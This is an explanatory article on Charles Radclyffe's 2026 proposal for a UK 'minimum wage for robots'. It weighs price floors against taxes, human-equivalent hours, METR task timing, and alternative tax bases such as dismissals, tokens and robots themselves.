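# Charles Radclyffe's proposal for a "minimum wage for robots"

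## What Charles Radclyffe proposed in May 2026

The "minimum wage for robots" is a proposal to charge companies in the United Kingdom for using artificial intelligence (AI) to do work that people would otherwise do. Charles Radclyffe, who runs an AI company in Cardiff, proposed it in an interview with Huw Thomas of the BBC in early May 2026, shortly before the 7 May election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. He wanted the charge to slow the spread of AI through British firms, to give the government time to deal with its effects on jobs.

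The proposal responds to worries about both jobs and public revenue. British governments raise much of their revenue from wages, through income tax and national insurance, and software that takes over a clerk's tasks earns no wage to tax. Proposals for a "robot tax", which would tax the machine instead of the worker it replaces, have circulated for years. Radclyffe, who proposes a version of this tax, sells the kind of software he wants the government to tax.

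### The interview

Radclyffe told the BBC that the government needed a "lever" over the rollout of AI. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which retold the interview, he thought policymakers were moving too slowly for the pace of AI adoption. He argued that a tax on robots and AI "employees" would "throttle" adoption and "create a more level playing field". It would also let ministers step in if AI did too much damage to jobs, and make firms that hand human tasks to AI contribute more to the economy.

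The words "lever" and "throttle" both suggest something adjustable, which leaves two readings of the plan. The charge could be high enough from the first day to slow every firm a little, or Parliament could introduce it at a low rate and raise it only if unemployment climbed. Radclyffe did not choose between them. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to buy AI software this year, because on the second reading it might pay almost nothing for a long time.

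Radclyffe said that companies using AI were not yet making widespread job cuts but were visibly recruiting less. Displacement, the loss of work to a machine, includes both employees whom firms dismiss and applicants whom they never hire. Lost hiring is harder to see because nobody receives a redundancy notice, and a tax that applied only when firms dismissed staff would not cover it. Radclyffe saw the danger among white-collar workers in cities like Cardiff, and warned that some people could be out of work "for the rest of their lives".

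Radclyffe cited his own company's invoices as evidence. In TechFinitive's *Yes, let’s tax the AI bots, but that isn’t enough*, the technology journalist Nicole Kobie quotes him as telling the BBC that each bill his company sends for a month of AI work represents one job that has left the economy and "moved into a data centre". He also said that AI would take 20 seconds to do data entry that takes a person two weeks.

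### Radclyffe and his company

Radclyffe read law at Cambridge but never practised. His London Tech Week speaker biography, *Charles Radclyffe*, lists three successful exits as an entrepreneur, senior roles at the Royal Bank of Canada and Deutsche Bank, and time as chief executive of BIPB, a data analytics firm. He says he became concerned with the ethics of technology while at BIPB. He later became head of AI at the investment firm Fidelity. There, he told Patrick Grady in *5 Q’s with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*, he noticed that investors wanted data on how well companies managed the risks of their own technology but could not get it.

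EthicsGrade, which he founded with Will Llewelyn in 2019, was meant to supply that data. It published ratings of companies' conduct in digital matters and invited the companies to add private information through a survey. TechRound's company profile, *EthicsGrade*, describes how firms were slow to hand over this information, but the survey software led to a different business. The software chose the 60 most relevant of 300 questions for each company and drafted answers to them. Customers wanted to use the drafting tool for other organizations' questionnaires too.

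EA Global AI, the company Radclyffe now runs, sells that kind of tool. Large firms spend a great deal of time on forms such as requests for proposals when they bid for a contract, due diligence questionnaires from investors, environmental disclosures and compliance checks. TechRound's *EA Global AI* explains that a user uploads the form and the software fills it in from the firm's previously approved answers. Business News Wales' *EA Global AI Appoints Remco Schut as Head of Strategic Accounts* (2026) gives 2020 as the founding date and describes the time saving as "days to minutes". Junior staff in banks, suppliers and consultancies do this kind of office work, so Radclyffe has a close view of at least one part of the labour market he was talking about.

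The company's own publicity is partly at odds with the interview, though. In TechRound's *EA Global AI Limited*, the firm presents its product as an aid to human expertise, not a replacement for it. The software drafts answers and links each one to its source, and a member of staff checks and approves the draft. Users report a 66 percent cut in bid preparation time. If that figure is right, a third of the work remains, and a bidding team of three could either pursue three times as many contracts or shrink to one person. Only in the second case would each invoice mean a lost job. Radclyffe gave no staffing figures for any customer, so his remark to the BBC is better read as an informed seller's impression than as a count.

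### Wages, payroll tax and robot taxes

The phrase "minimum wage for robots" borrows from the UK's National Living Wage, the legal minimum hourly pay for workers aged 21 and over, which has been £12.71 since April 2026. On top of wages, employers pay employer national insurance, a payroll tax of 15 percent on each employee's earnings above £5,000 a year. For someone on the National Living Wage who works 37.5 hours a week, annual pay is about £24,800 and the employer's national insurance is about £2,970, before any reliefs. A firm that buys software to do the same job pays the supplier's price but no national insurance.

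A robot tax is any tax aimed at machines or software because they replace human labour. Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, gave the idea its best-known form in 2017. As Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, reported, Gates started from a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income; a robot that takes over the work should, he argued, bear tax at a similar level. The same year Sam Mitha, a former official of the UK tax authority HMRC, set out what Britain could actually do. Mitha (2017) listed four options:

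- taxing firms on a notional income for each robot,
- putting a levy on spending on robots,
- raising value added tax on them,
- withdrawing the tax relief that firms get for buying them.

Mitha also wanted a legal definition of a robot and a duty on companies to report how many they use. Britain would need both before it could collect much. Gates returned to the subject in August 2026, three months after Radclyffe's interview. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reported his complaint that the tax system pushes firms towards machines. Gates now also wanted to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers count to bill for the use of AI language models.

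Radclyffe called his proposal a "minimum wage for robots", but most of what he told the BBC describes a tax. Under a minimum wage, the law forbids sales below a certain price and the seller keeps the money, whereas a tax goes to the state. A literal minimum wage for software would therefore enrich AI suppliers, including Radclyffe's firm.

### What he left open

Radclyffe named no rate for the tax, and nothing in the BBC report sets it equal to the National Living Wage, though the slogan could easily be read that way. His own business charges customers the minimum wage for the hours a person would have needed to do the work, but he did not tell the BBC that the tax should be set the same way.

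He also did not define the tax base, or what exactly would be taxed. It could be hours of machine time, hours of human work saved, tokens, spending on software or the resulting profits, and each would affect different firms. His references to AI "employees" suggest machines that can be counted like staff, but form-filling software does not come in such units. One subscription may save forty people an hour of work a week each without replacing any of them.

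Radclyffe's statements differ on who should pay. In May he spoke of companies that use AI. In June he turned to the suppliers. *The UK Needs an AI Strategy Grounded in Reality* (Radclyffe, 2026), a column for Business News Wales, called for separate tax treatment for AI companies so that they "give back to the public purse", because the state loses the income tax and national insurance that would have come with a human worker. Companies that use AI might bear much the same cost either way, since suppliers can raise their prices, but the two versions need different laws. Britain can tax a company in Cardiff that uses AI through its existing tax return, but many of the suppliers are abroad.

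The June column also emphasised making good lost revenue, whereas the interview had presented the charge as a way to buy time. These aims conflict when setting a rate. If the charge is low enough for firms to carry on as before, it raises money without slowing adoption. A charge high enough to make them keep their staff would slow adoption but raise little, although the Treasury would still collect tax on the wages. Radclyffe did not say which aim he would put first, what the government should spend the proceeds on or who would collect the charge. HMRC is the obvious candidate, as it already runs national insurance, and the Senedd cannot create a new tax without Westminster's agreement.

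### The replies

The BBC put the idea to Oliver Conger, managing director of British Rototherm, a Welsh manufacturer more than 170 years old, who thought it was too early for this kind of policy. *Showing, Not Telling* (Conger, 2025) describes how his company uses robots to carry materials across the shop floor, robotic arms that weld alongside staff, and AI "employees" that appear on the organisation chart. The welders chose their robot after visiting suppliers, and they now program it. Conger reports that productivity rose more over 18 to 24 months than at any other time in his roughly 15 years in charge.

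Conger's factory contrasts with Radclyffe's invoices because the machine there appears to have made existing workers more productive without pushing them out. Conger gives no figures for how many people the company employs or would have taken on, so the example is weak evidence about hiring. It does show how awkward the tax would be to apply, because an inspector would have to decide whether a welding robot operated by a welder is doing a person's work or is simply a better tool.

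The Treasury also gave the BBC a statement. Its policy that spring was to attract AI firms and study the technology's effects. AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported that in March the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had invited AI entrepreneurs to Britain and announced a £500 million fund and an institute to monitor AI's effect on productivity and jobs.

In Wales the parties were days from an election, and their programmes treated AI mainly as a source of growth. Welsh Labour, then in government, promised a charter for responsible AI in public services, short courses in AI skills and a lifelong retraining guarantee, according to LabourList (2026). The Welsh Conservatives' *Fix Wales* (2026) mentioned AI only in connection with growth zones, and ruled out a basic income paid for by the Welsh Government. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, came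 nearest to Radclyffe's concerns. Its policy statement *Digital* calls for "worker-led adoption of AI" and the protection of workers' rights, but makes no commitment on how fast adoption should happen. None of these documents contains a tax on AI. After the vote the Senedd elected Plaid's leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, as first minister, according to the Institute for Government.

### The argument in four premises

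Radclyffe made his case in the loose way people do in interviews. Put in order, it needs four claims to be true:

1. AI is displacing workers. Radclyffe's evidence is the fall in recruitment he observes and the work his own software takes over. But firms also hire less when interest rates or payroll taxes rise, so a fall in recruitment shows displacement only once someone has separated out those causes.

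2. The competition between machines and workers is uneven. This is the "level playing field" of the interview, and the June column supplies the reason: an employer's wage bill brings in income tax and national insurance, while a software bill does not. The claim could justify a charge by itself, even to someone who has no wish to slow AI down, since correcting a bias in the tax system is a reasonable aim at any speed of adoption.

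3. A charge would slow adoption. If software does in seconds what takes a person two weeks, the saving may be so large that firms pay the tax and replace the worker anyway. They might also shift the work to a country without the tax. Radclyffe offered no estimate of how firms would respond to any particular rate.

4. Slower adoption would leave people better off. Delay has a cost, in productivity that firms and their customers go without, and it helps workers only if someone uses the time. Radclyffe assumed the government would, having just complained that it moves too slowly.

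## What a minimum wage for a machine would be

These claims are hard to test without knowing what kind of charge the slogan describes. A "minimum wage for robots" could mean a legal minimum price for AI work, a tax on that work, or pay that goes to the machine. Radclyffe mostly described a tax. In the BBC's report of the interview, *AI firms should face 'minimum wage for robots' to limit job cuts*, Thomas reports that he called for "a tax on its rollout".

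The charge also depends on whether the law counts the hours the machine works or the hours a person would need for the same job. Software may finish in seconds what takes a clerk days, so the same hourly rate would produce a far smaller charge if the law counted the machine's time.

### A price floor, a tax or a wage

Suppose a firm can buy software that does one hour of a clerk's work for £5. A price floor of £12.71, the current National Living Wage, would forbid the supplier to sell that work for less, so the firm would pay the supplier £7.71 more. Wales has had a price floor for alcohol since 2020, and the extra money that drinkers pay goes to the drinks trade, not to the Welsh Government. A tax of £12.71 on the same hour of clerk's work would go to the Treasury.

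| Rule | Firm pays | Supplier keeps | Treasury receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | £5.00 | £5.00 | nothing |
| Price floor of £12.71 | £12.71 | £12.71 | nothing |
| Tax of £12.71, supplier's price unchanged | £17.71 | £5.00 | £12.71 |

The table leaves out ordinary taxes, such as corporation tax on the supplier's profit. It also assumes that a supplier facing the tax holds its price at £5. The supplier might instead cut its price to keep customers, and would then bear part of the tax itself.

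A price floor makes every sale more profitable, so suppliers would have more reason to look for customers even though the higher price would put customers off. Suppliers could also compete through rebates or free extras, which would bring the real price back down. Many suppliers are abroad, so part of the money would leave Britain. In TechFinitive, Nicole Kobie complained that big technology companies like robot taxes because "they still get paid" while their customers cover the cost of the disruption. Her complaint fits a price floor better than a tax, because a supplier whose product is taxed earns no more on each sale and probably sells less.

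The two rules also affect different firms. Specialist software that costs £15 for each hour of human work is already above the price floor, so only the tax would affect it, raising the cost to £27.71. A firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers pays no AI supplier, so a price floor would not apply to the firm, but Parliament could still tax its use of the model.

Taken literally, a wage is pay to someone who could turn the job down and who has to live on the money. The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2017), in *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, imagined Nexus, a robot that operates a harvester. He argued that Nexus would deserve a living wage only if it became conscious, and that it would then deserve the vote as well. Until then, Nexus is as much a piece of equipment as the harvester. Its "wage" would be a figure invented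 for tax purposes, like the notional income for each robot in Mitha's list of options. Varoufakis expected such figures to set the tax authorities against business and to encourage tax avoidance and corruption.

In practice, a minimum wage for robots would be either a price floor or a tax. A tax suits Radclyffe's aims better because it slows the purchase of robots without letting sellers profit from the higher price, and it gives the government money to spend on people who lose work.

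### Machine hours and human-equivalent hours

Radclyffe's data-entry example, up to two weeks by hand against 20 seconds by machine, shows how far apart the two measures are. At 37.5 hours a week, the full-time figure that the trade magazine Employee Benefits uses, two weeks come to 75 hours. A charge of £12.71 an hour would then mean:

- By machine time, 20 seconds at £12.71 an hour costs about 7p.
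- By human time, 75 hours at £12.71 an hour costs about £953.

The human-time bill is 13,500 times the machine-time bill. Two weeks is the top of Radclyffe's range, and most jobs would show a smaller gap. If the software took the same 20 seconds to do a task that used to take one working day, the human-time bill would be about £95, still 1,350 times the machine-time bill.

No firm would keep a clerk for two weeks to avoid a charge of 7p. A charge on machine hours would also shrink as AI improved, since software that ran twice as fast would incur half the charge. Machine hours are hard to measure, too. A data centre may share one chip among many customers or spread one customer's request over many chips, so a request that takes 20 seconds for the user could use much more or much less than 20 seconds of chip time.

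Charging by machine hours makes more sense for physical robots. A robot that carries materials across British Rototherm's factory at about walking pace does roughly an hour of human work in an hour, so 75 hours of carrying would cost the company £953. The charge would therefore be high for British Rototherm, which says it is moving its staff into new roles, and very low for the office software that Radclyffe is worried about.

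A human-equivalent hour, meaning an hour a person would have needed for the work, avoids this problem. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026), wages, contracts and social protections have for two centuries treated working time as a reliable guide to output, and AI has broken that connection. A lawyer with AI agents, for example, can finish in minutes what used to take hours. Counting human-equivalent hours restores the connection by converting output back into the time it used to take, so the charge stays the same however fast the machine becomes. But no meter can measure these hours, so someone has to estimate them, as they would for a tax on what Bill Gates calls a "unit of labour".

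The hourly rate raises a smaller problem. The Low Pay Commission, an independent body of employers, trade unionists and experts that advises the government on minimum pay, has recommended £13.21 from April 2027. At that rate Radclyffe's spreadsheet would cost 7.3p if charged for the machine's time, or £991 if charged for the time a human would take. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, a commentary for the Resolution Foundation think tank, explains that the commission chose a rise of 3.9 percent because the labour market was weak. Keeping the rate at two-thirds of median pay would have meant a rise of 5.7 percent, to about £13.43.

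If AI put many people out of work, the commission would have reason to hold down the National Living Wage. That restraint makes sense for people's wages, but a machine charge tied to the same rate would rise more slowly just when Radclyffe would want it to rise faster. A separate rate would suit his purpose better, even if the phrase "minimum wage for robots" no longer fit.

### How Radclyffe charges his own customers

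Radclyffe's company already charges the minimum wage for each hour that its own AI estimates a person would have needed to do the work. A spreadsheet that used to take two weeks would cost the customer about £953. In his column of 25 June 2026, Radclyffe connects the decision to bill this way with a period when he was unemployed, and concedes that it is "odd" for the founder of an AI company to warn about lost jobs.

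The company charges by human time and keeps that money. Radclyffe's call for AI companies to pay tax differently is a separate point in the same column. His pricing shows that customers will accept a bill in human-equivalent hours, but not that they would accept a tax of the same size on top.

If the proposal is for a price floor, it is fair to suspect Radclyffe of self-interest, because he sells the product whose minimum price he wants set. If the law made every supplier charge what he charges, he would give up nothing, while rivals with cheap subscriptions would have to raise their prices to match his. The law would then create a "level playing field" between AI companies as much as between machines and people.

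A tax would hurt Radclyffe. A full-time clerk on the National Living Wage costs an employer about £14.23 an hour including employer national insurance, or about £1,070 for two weeks. Radclyffe's customer pays £953 for the same work, saves a little over £110, and gets the result at once. A tax of £12.71 per human-equivalent hour would double the customer's bill to roughly £1,900. To stay cheaper than the clerk, Radclyffe would have to cut his price by almost nine-tenths, from £12.71 to less than £1.52 an hour. He gets publicity from the proposal, as anyone does from an interview, but a tax is mostly what he described to the BBC, so the proposal is hard to attribute to commercial interest.

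Under Radclyffe's billing method, the seller's own software estimates the hours, and a longer estimate means a larger bill. Customers can check the estimate against their records of how long staff used to take. If the state taxed the same hours, the seller and the customer would both want a low estimate, and neither would have any reason to correct it. Kobie expects this too, writing that if the work bots complete is taxed, they will "become a lot less productive on paper".

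### When a firm would still switch

A firm that looks only at cost will replace a worker with AI when

*AI's price per human-equivalent hour + charge per human-equivalent hour < the worker's cost per hour.*

Leaving payroll tax aside, AI undercuts a worker who costs £13 an hour if it can do an hour of that worker's job for less than £13. With a charge of £12.71 for each hour of human work replaced, the supplier's price would have to be below 29p. For a worker who costs £30 an hour, the limit would fall only to £17.29. Software that costs £5 for each hour of human work would therefore no longer be worth buying to replace the £13 worker, but would still save the firm £12.29 an hour on the £30 worker. Employer national insurance adds about £1.57 to the hourly cost of a full-time employee on £13 and £4.12 for one on £30, which raises both limits but doesn't change which worker it pays to replace.

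A flat charge therefore protects the lowest-paid work most. Some of the white-collar workers Radclyffe worries about are low-paid. He described departments in big companies where staff pick up incoming requests and "churn through" a task list, and they may earn little more than the legal minimum. The charge would do much less for accountants, solicitors and software developers, who earn a good deal more. To protect a worker who costs £30 an hour from software that costs £5 an hour, the charge would have to be at least £25 an hour, about twice the National Living Wage. At that level, AI would be too expensive for nearly all clerical work, including jobs that firms struggle to fill.

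The government could instead set the charge as a percentage of the pay of whoever would have done the work. That would protect well-paid and low-paid jobs in the same proportion. But the tax office would need to know whether a trainee or a partner would have drafted a contract, and how long it would have taken.

Even the £13 worker is less safe than the 29p limit suggests. Over a 75-hour task, 29p an hour comes to £21.75. A supplier whose software does the job in 20 seconds might well accept that if it couldn't get more. The worker's safety depends on the lowest price at which a supplier can profitably sell the equivalent of an hour of human work, and little public information exists on this. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord makes a similar complaint about forecasts of AI progress, which extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can do but ignore the cost of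 doing them.

Time spent checking the software's work has the opposite effect. Suppose someone on the same pay spends 20 minutes reviewing each hour of work the software takes over. For the £13 worker, the review costs £4.33. If the charge covers the full hour, the firm would not use the software even if it were free. If the charge covers only the 40 minutes the firm actually saves, it falls to £8.47, and the firm would switch if the software cost less than about 19p for each hour of work it took over. A law based on human-equivalent hours would have to specify whether to count the full hour or only the time saved, and counting only the time saved would also require an estimate of the checking time.

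### Who would measure the hours

HMRC could let companies estimate their own human-equivalent hours and audit some of the estimates, but the auditors would need a standard to check against. The best guide to what setting one would involve comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to do it, and pays people to do the tasks to find out.

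*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. For the largest group of tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI, while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, but still had to estimate the times for 21 of their 169 tasks. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, called timing and constructing tasks "super expensive".

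People differ widely in how long they take, so the result depends on how their times are averaged. METR uses the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of their times multiplied together. If one clerk needs 30 hours for a spreadsheet and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 hours and the ordinary average is 75. At £12.71 an hour, the charge is £763 using the geometric mean and £953 using the ordinary average. The January article reports a similar difference in METR's own data, with the ordinary average raising the times by around 25 percent.

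The choice of whose time to measure matters even more. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. For a job that takes a maintainer one hour, the charge would be £12.71 based on the maintainer's time and £64 to £229 based on the contractor's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its figures fit the time a new recruit or freelancer would take and probably overstate the time of someone who knows the job. A tax would usually apply to software that replaces an experienced employee, so basing it on outsiders' times would tend to set it too high.

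Such errors matter less to METR because it mainly wants to know how fast AI is improving. If every human time is too long by the same proportion, the rate of improvement comes out the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted under a pseudonym in late November, supports this. The time AI takes to double the length of the tasks it can do changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But the task lengths themselves changed by a factor of 2.3, up or down, when the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error of that size in the estimate for Radclyffe's spreadsheet could make the charge as low as about £414 or as high as about £2,190.

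Some British taxes are based on estimates. Business rates, the tax on commercial property, depend on an official estimate of what each building would fetch in yearly rent. HMRC could similarly publish standard times for common tasks, such as a set number of minutes for an invoice or a page of a supplier questionnaire, instead of measuring each job. This might work tolerably for the repetitive office work that Radclyffe's software does, but it would work much less well for programming or legal research, where two tasks with the same name can differ tenfold in difficulty.

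### When nobody does the task by hand

An official who values a shop can check the figure against the rents of similar shops nearby. Estimates of how long a task would take a person become harder to check this way as AI spreads, because fewer people still do the work and can be timed.

METR has already run into this among software developers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, it paid 57 of them to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2026) reported in February that the results had become unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which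 probably made the problem worse. Even so, the experiment shows how quickly the comparison between work with and without AI can disappear in a trade that adopts AI early, because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

Longer tasks cost more to time. The longest that Kwa and colleagues used take a skilled person about 30 hours. Timing one of these once means paying a professional for most of a week, and a reliable average needs more than one attempt. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities of public models were becoming harder to measure.

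Tax officials could avoid new tests by using the last times firms recorded before automating, but those times would gradually become outdated. A clerk who needed 75 hours for a spreadsheet in 2025 might have needed 20 by 2030 with better ordinary software, yet the firm would still owe tax on 75. Timing people again could also overstate the hours needed, since anyone who has not done the task by hand for years will be slow at it.

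Some work that AI does has no earlier human time to record because nobody did it before. Suppose a company uses AI to search 10,000 old contracts for a risky clause, and a person would have needed 20 minutes for each. The company would be charged more than £42,000 for 3,333 human-equivalent hours. But it would never have paid people to read all the contracts, so no one has lost work. METR's developers also said they were taking on different kinds of tasks now that they had AI. A charge on all human-equivalent hours would discourage this extra work as well as the displacement that Radclyffe wants to slow. Exempting the extra work would mean asking each firm what it would have done without AI.

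Outdated standard times would matter less if the charge were temporary. Radclyffe told the BBC that he wanted it to "manage the transition". A list of times from 2026 might be usable for a few years, but officials would need to collect them soon, while firms still have staff who do the work by hand.

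## What counts as taxable AI work

Human-equivalent hours are one of at least five things Parliament could tax. It could also charge firms when they dismiss workers, charge for the tokens or computing power that AI uses, tax the machine, or tax the extra profit from automation. Bill Gates has backed three of the five since 2017.

Some hard cases show how much the five differ. A macro, a short program that repeats steps in a spreadsheet, can save a clerk weeks of manual work, but nobody calls it AI. A self-checkout till replaces a cashier by having the customer do the scanning. British Rototherm has AI "employees" and delivery robots. A chatbot may let one clerk do the work of two. A new firm may automate from its first day and never hire anyone who could lose a job. A firm may also bypass the AI suppliers by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers.

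### The dismissed worker

The most literal way to tax displacement is to charge a firm after it dismisses someone. In *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, Abbott and Bogenschneider (2018) proposed such a tax, based on American unemployment insurance, for which many states charge employers more if they have laid off more people. The states already collect the layoff figures. The US Treasury would decide which layoffs were due to automation and charge the employer an extra federal tax on those. Britain could do something similar, since employers must already notify the government before they make 20 or more people redundant at one site. They give their reasons on the official form, where new technology is one of the options.

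New York has tried the reporting half of this idea without the tax. Since March 2025, the state's mass layoff notice form has included a checkbox for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) found that none cited AI or automation. In December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no such notice, although US employers had publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI since January, about a fifth of all cuts.

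The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the larger one covers the whole country and New York never made clear whether the checkbox was compulsory or whether AI had to be the only cause. But employers owed nothing for ticking it, and a tax would give them all a reason to leave it blank. Nicole Kobie predicted in TechFinitive that firms would "say the redundancies are for business reasons, not bots". They might be right, since a company that loses a contract, buys AI software and dismisses ten people in the same month has no single reason for the dismissals.

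A tighter definition would help a little. One of the New York bills that National Law Review describes would require notice, not a tax. It covers firms that eliminate positions or cut hours by at least 25 percent of total workforce time within twelve months, where AI or other automation is a substantial cause. A firm that kept every position and cut hours by 20 percent a year would stay below the hours threshold, but nearly half the hours would be gone in three years.

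Firms could also avoid the tax by laying workers off before it takes effect. Abbott and Bogenschneider expected them to do so while lawmakers were still debating it, and concluded that the tax would have to be backdated to an earlier count of employees. Backdating would not help with jobs that disappear without a dismissal. If one bank dismisses 50 clerks and hires 60 engineers, while a rival doesn't replace 50 clerks who leave, only the first bank pays, even though it has grown and its rival has shrunk. Rebecca Christie, a fellow at the economic think tank Bruegel, singled out firms whose total headcount rises as an especially difficult case for any robot tax.

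A tax on dismissals would miss almost all the awkward cases. A new firm has nobody to dismiss, and a clerk who uses a chatbot keeps the job, even if the firm would otherwise have hired a second clerk. Supermarkets can avoid the tax by introducing self-checkout tills as cashiers leave voluntarily. The tax could even worsen the fall in recruitment that worries Radclyffe, because each new employee is someone the firm might later be taxed for dismissing.

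### A unit of labour, whoever performs it

In September 2026 Gates proposed a tax base that does not depend on whether workers are dismissed. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the law could define a unit of labour and charge "the same FICA tax that a human worker would pay" whether a person or a robot delivered it, as The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026) reported. FICA, the American payroll tax, generally takes 7.65 percent of wages from the employee and the same from the employer, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026).

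Under a British version of the "minimum wage for robots", employers would pay much less than the minimum wage. Employer national insurance at 15 percent of the National Living Wage is £1.91 an hour, so the tax on Radclyffe's 75-hour spreadsheet would be £143, while the full wage would be £953. The employer would report the hours alongside its ordinary payroll.

Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, has come closest to explaining how this might work. According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, he took the idea from Switzerland's income tax on the rent that homeowners could charge for their own homes. Oberson would similarly tax a robot's owner on the approximate salary that a replaced worker should have received.

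Varoufakis objects that such a salary is fixed on the day the worker leaves. If Ken, who drives a farmer's harvester, loses his job to a robot, the tax office knows what Ken last earned but can only guess what he would be earning five years later. Some machines will also do work that no human ever did, so there will be no salary to copy. Parliament could avoid both problems by using the National Living Wage, which changes every April, for all work. But the tax on replacing a solicitor would then be the same per hour as the tax on replacing a filing clerk, and someone would still have to estimate the hours.

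Payroll taxes also have allowances for each person, such as the £5,000 threshold for employer national insurance, but software's work isn't divided among people. Suppose AI does 3,900 human-equivalent hours of work in a year. If two full-time clerks did that work on the National Living Wage, their employer would pay about £5,900 in national insurance. The employer would pay nothing if the work were split among ten part-timers on the same wage, each working 390 hours. A firm would therefore claim that its software had replaced part-timers, and nobody could disprove it.

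This tax base covers new firms and open-weight models, since it doesn't matter whether anyone was dismissed or who supplied the software. It also covers many tools that nobody means to tax. A macro that does two weeks of a clerk's work delivers the same units of labour as Radclyffe's software. If a chatbot lets one full-time clerk do the work of two, the firm would owe about £2,970 a year for giving an employee a better tool. Spencer Bastani, an economist whom Transformer interviewed, points out that a worker who earns more because of such a tool already brings in more tax.

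Self-checkout tills are even stranger because shoppers do the work without pay. If the tax counts the shopper as a human worker, the supermarket pays nothing because no human labour has been replaced. Counting the till as the worker would tax the supermarket for work its customers do.

### Tokens and computing power

Unlike units of labour, the tokens that Gates proposed taxing in August 2026 are already metered. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who wants to tax tokens, notes that AI companies track usage to work out what to charge their largest customers. The supplier could use its billing records to file the tax return.

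Casar's bill is the most detailed version of the idea. He introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would make two calculations and pay whichever came out higher:

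- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processed,
- 3 percent of what it received for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

These rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent. Higher unemployment would raise both rates automatically. This is close to the adjustable "throttle" that Radclyffe asked for, except that ministers would not have to decide when to use it.

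The double calculation is meant to prevent avoidance. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* excerpts an interview in which Casar says that companies might otherwise game the tax by changing what they call a token. Suppliers decide how their software splits text into tokens, so a company taxed on the number of tokens could halve its tax by making each one twice as long.

In practice, though, the bill is mainly a tax on revenue. A company that processes tokens worth $100 million and sells them for $100 million owes the larger of $2 million, based on the tokens' market value, and $3 million, based on revenue. The token calculation applies only when revenue falls below two-thirds of the tokens' market value, or $66.7 million in this example. That could happen if the company gave its AI away with another product or used it heavily for its own work.

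These rates would also raise far less than a tax based on wages. If Radclyffe's software uses £2 of tokens to complete the spreadsheet, a 3 percent tax raises 6p. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said he would accept 10 percent, which would raise 20p. The rate would have to be about 7,150 percent to raise the £143 that a payroll tax on the same work would bring in. At that rate, a student who used £2 of tokens to revise for an exam would also pay £143 in tax. The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much human work they replace, and the gap between what a token tax and a payroll tax would raise will widen if tokens get cheaper.

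Some automation, such as macros and ordinary self-checkout tills, uses no tokens. Rototherm's AI "employees" probably use them, if they are built on language models, but its delivery robots may not.

Computing power is a broader tax base. Casar has argued for measuring it alongside tokens, and Anthropic, the AI company, has suggested taxing computing hardware if AI systems become large consumers of resources. Electricity is the easiest part of computing power to meter. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill by Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, that would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. But data centres also store photographs, stream films and run bank accounts, and their electricity meters don't measure the power used for AI separately.

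For Britain, a tax on data centres would be particularly weak because much of the AI that British firms use runs abroad. A tax on tokens could instead apply where the customer is based. When a British business buys services from a foreign supplier, it usually accounts for the value added tax on its own return, and HMRC could require the same for tokens. The firm with an open-weight model would still escape both taxes, because it buys no tokens and its few computers would fall far below a one-megawatt threshold.

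### The machine itself

Gates's token tax would need a second tax to cover machines that move, which is presumably why he paired tokens with robots. The simplest robot tax is a single charge when a firm buys a robot. The seller could collect it, as shops collect value added tax, and nobody would need to know what happened to the firm's staff afterwards.

A robot tax would require a definition of a robot. Varoufakis gives the example of Ken, a harvester driver replaced by a robot. The harvester had already displaced far more farm workers than the robot did, so Varoufakis sees no good reason to tax only the robot. He also expects manufacturers to build the AI into the harvester, which would prevent the tax office from pricing the robotic part separately. The government would then have to drop the tax or extend it to all capital goods, including lathes and delivery vans.

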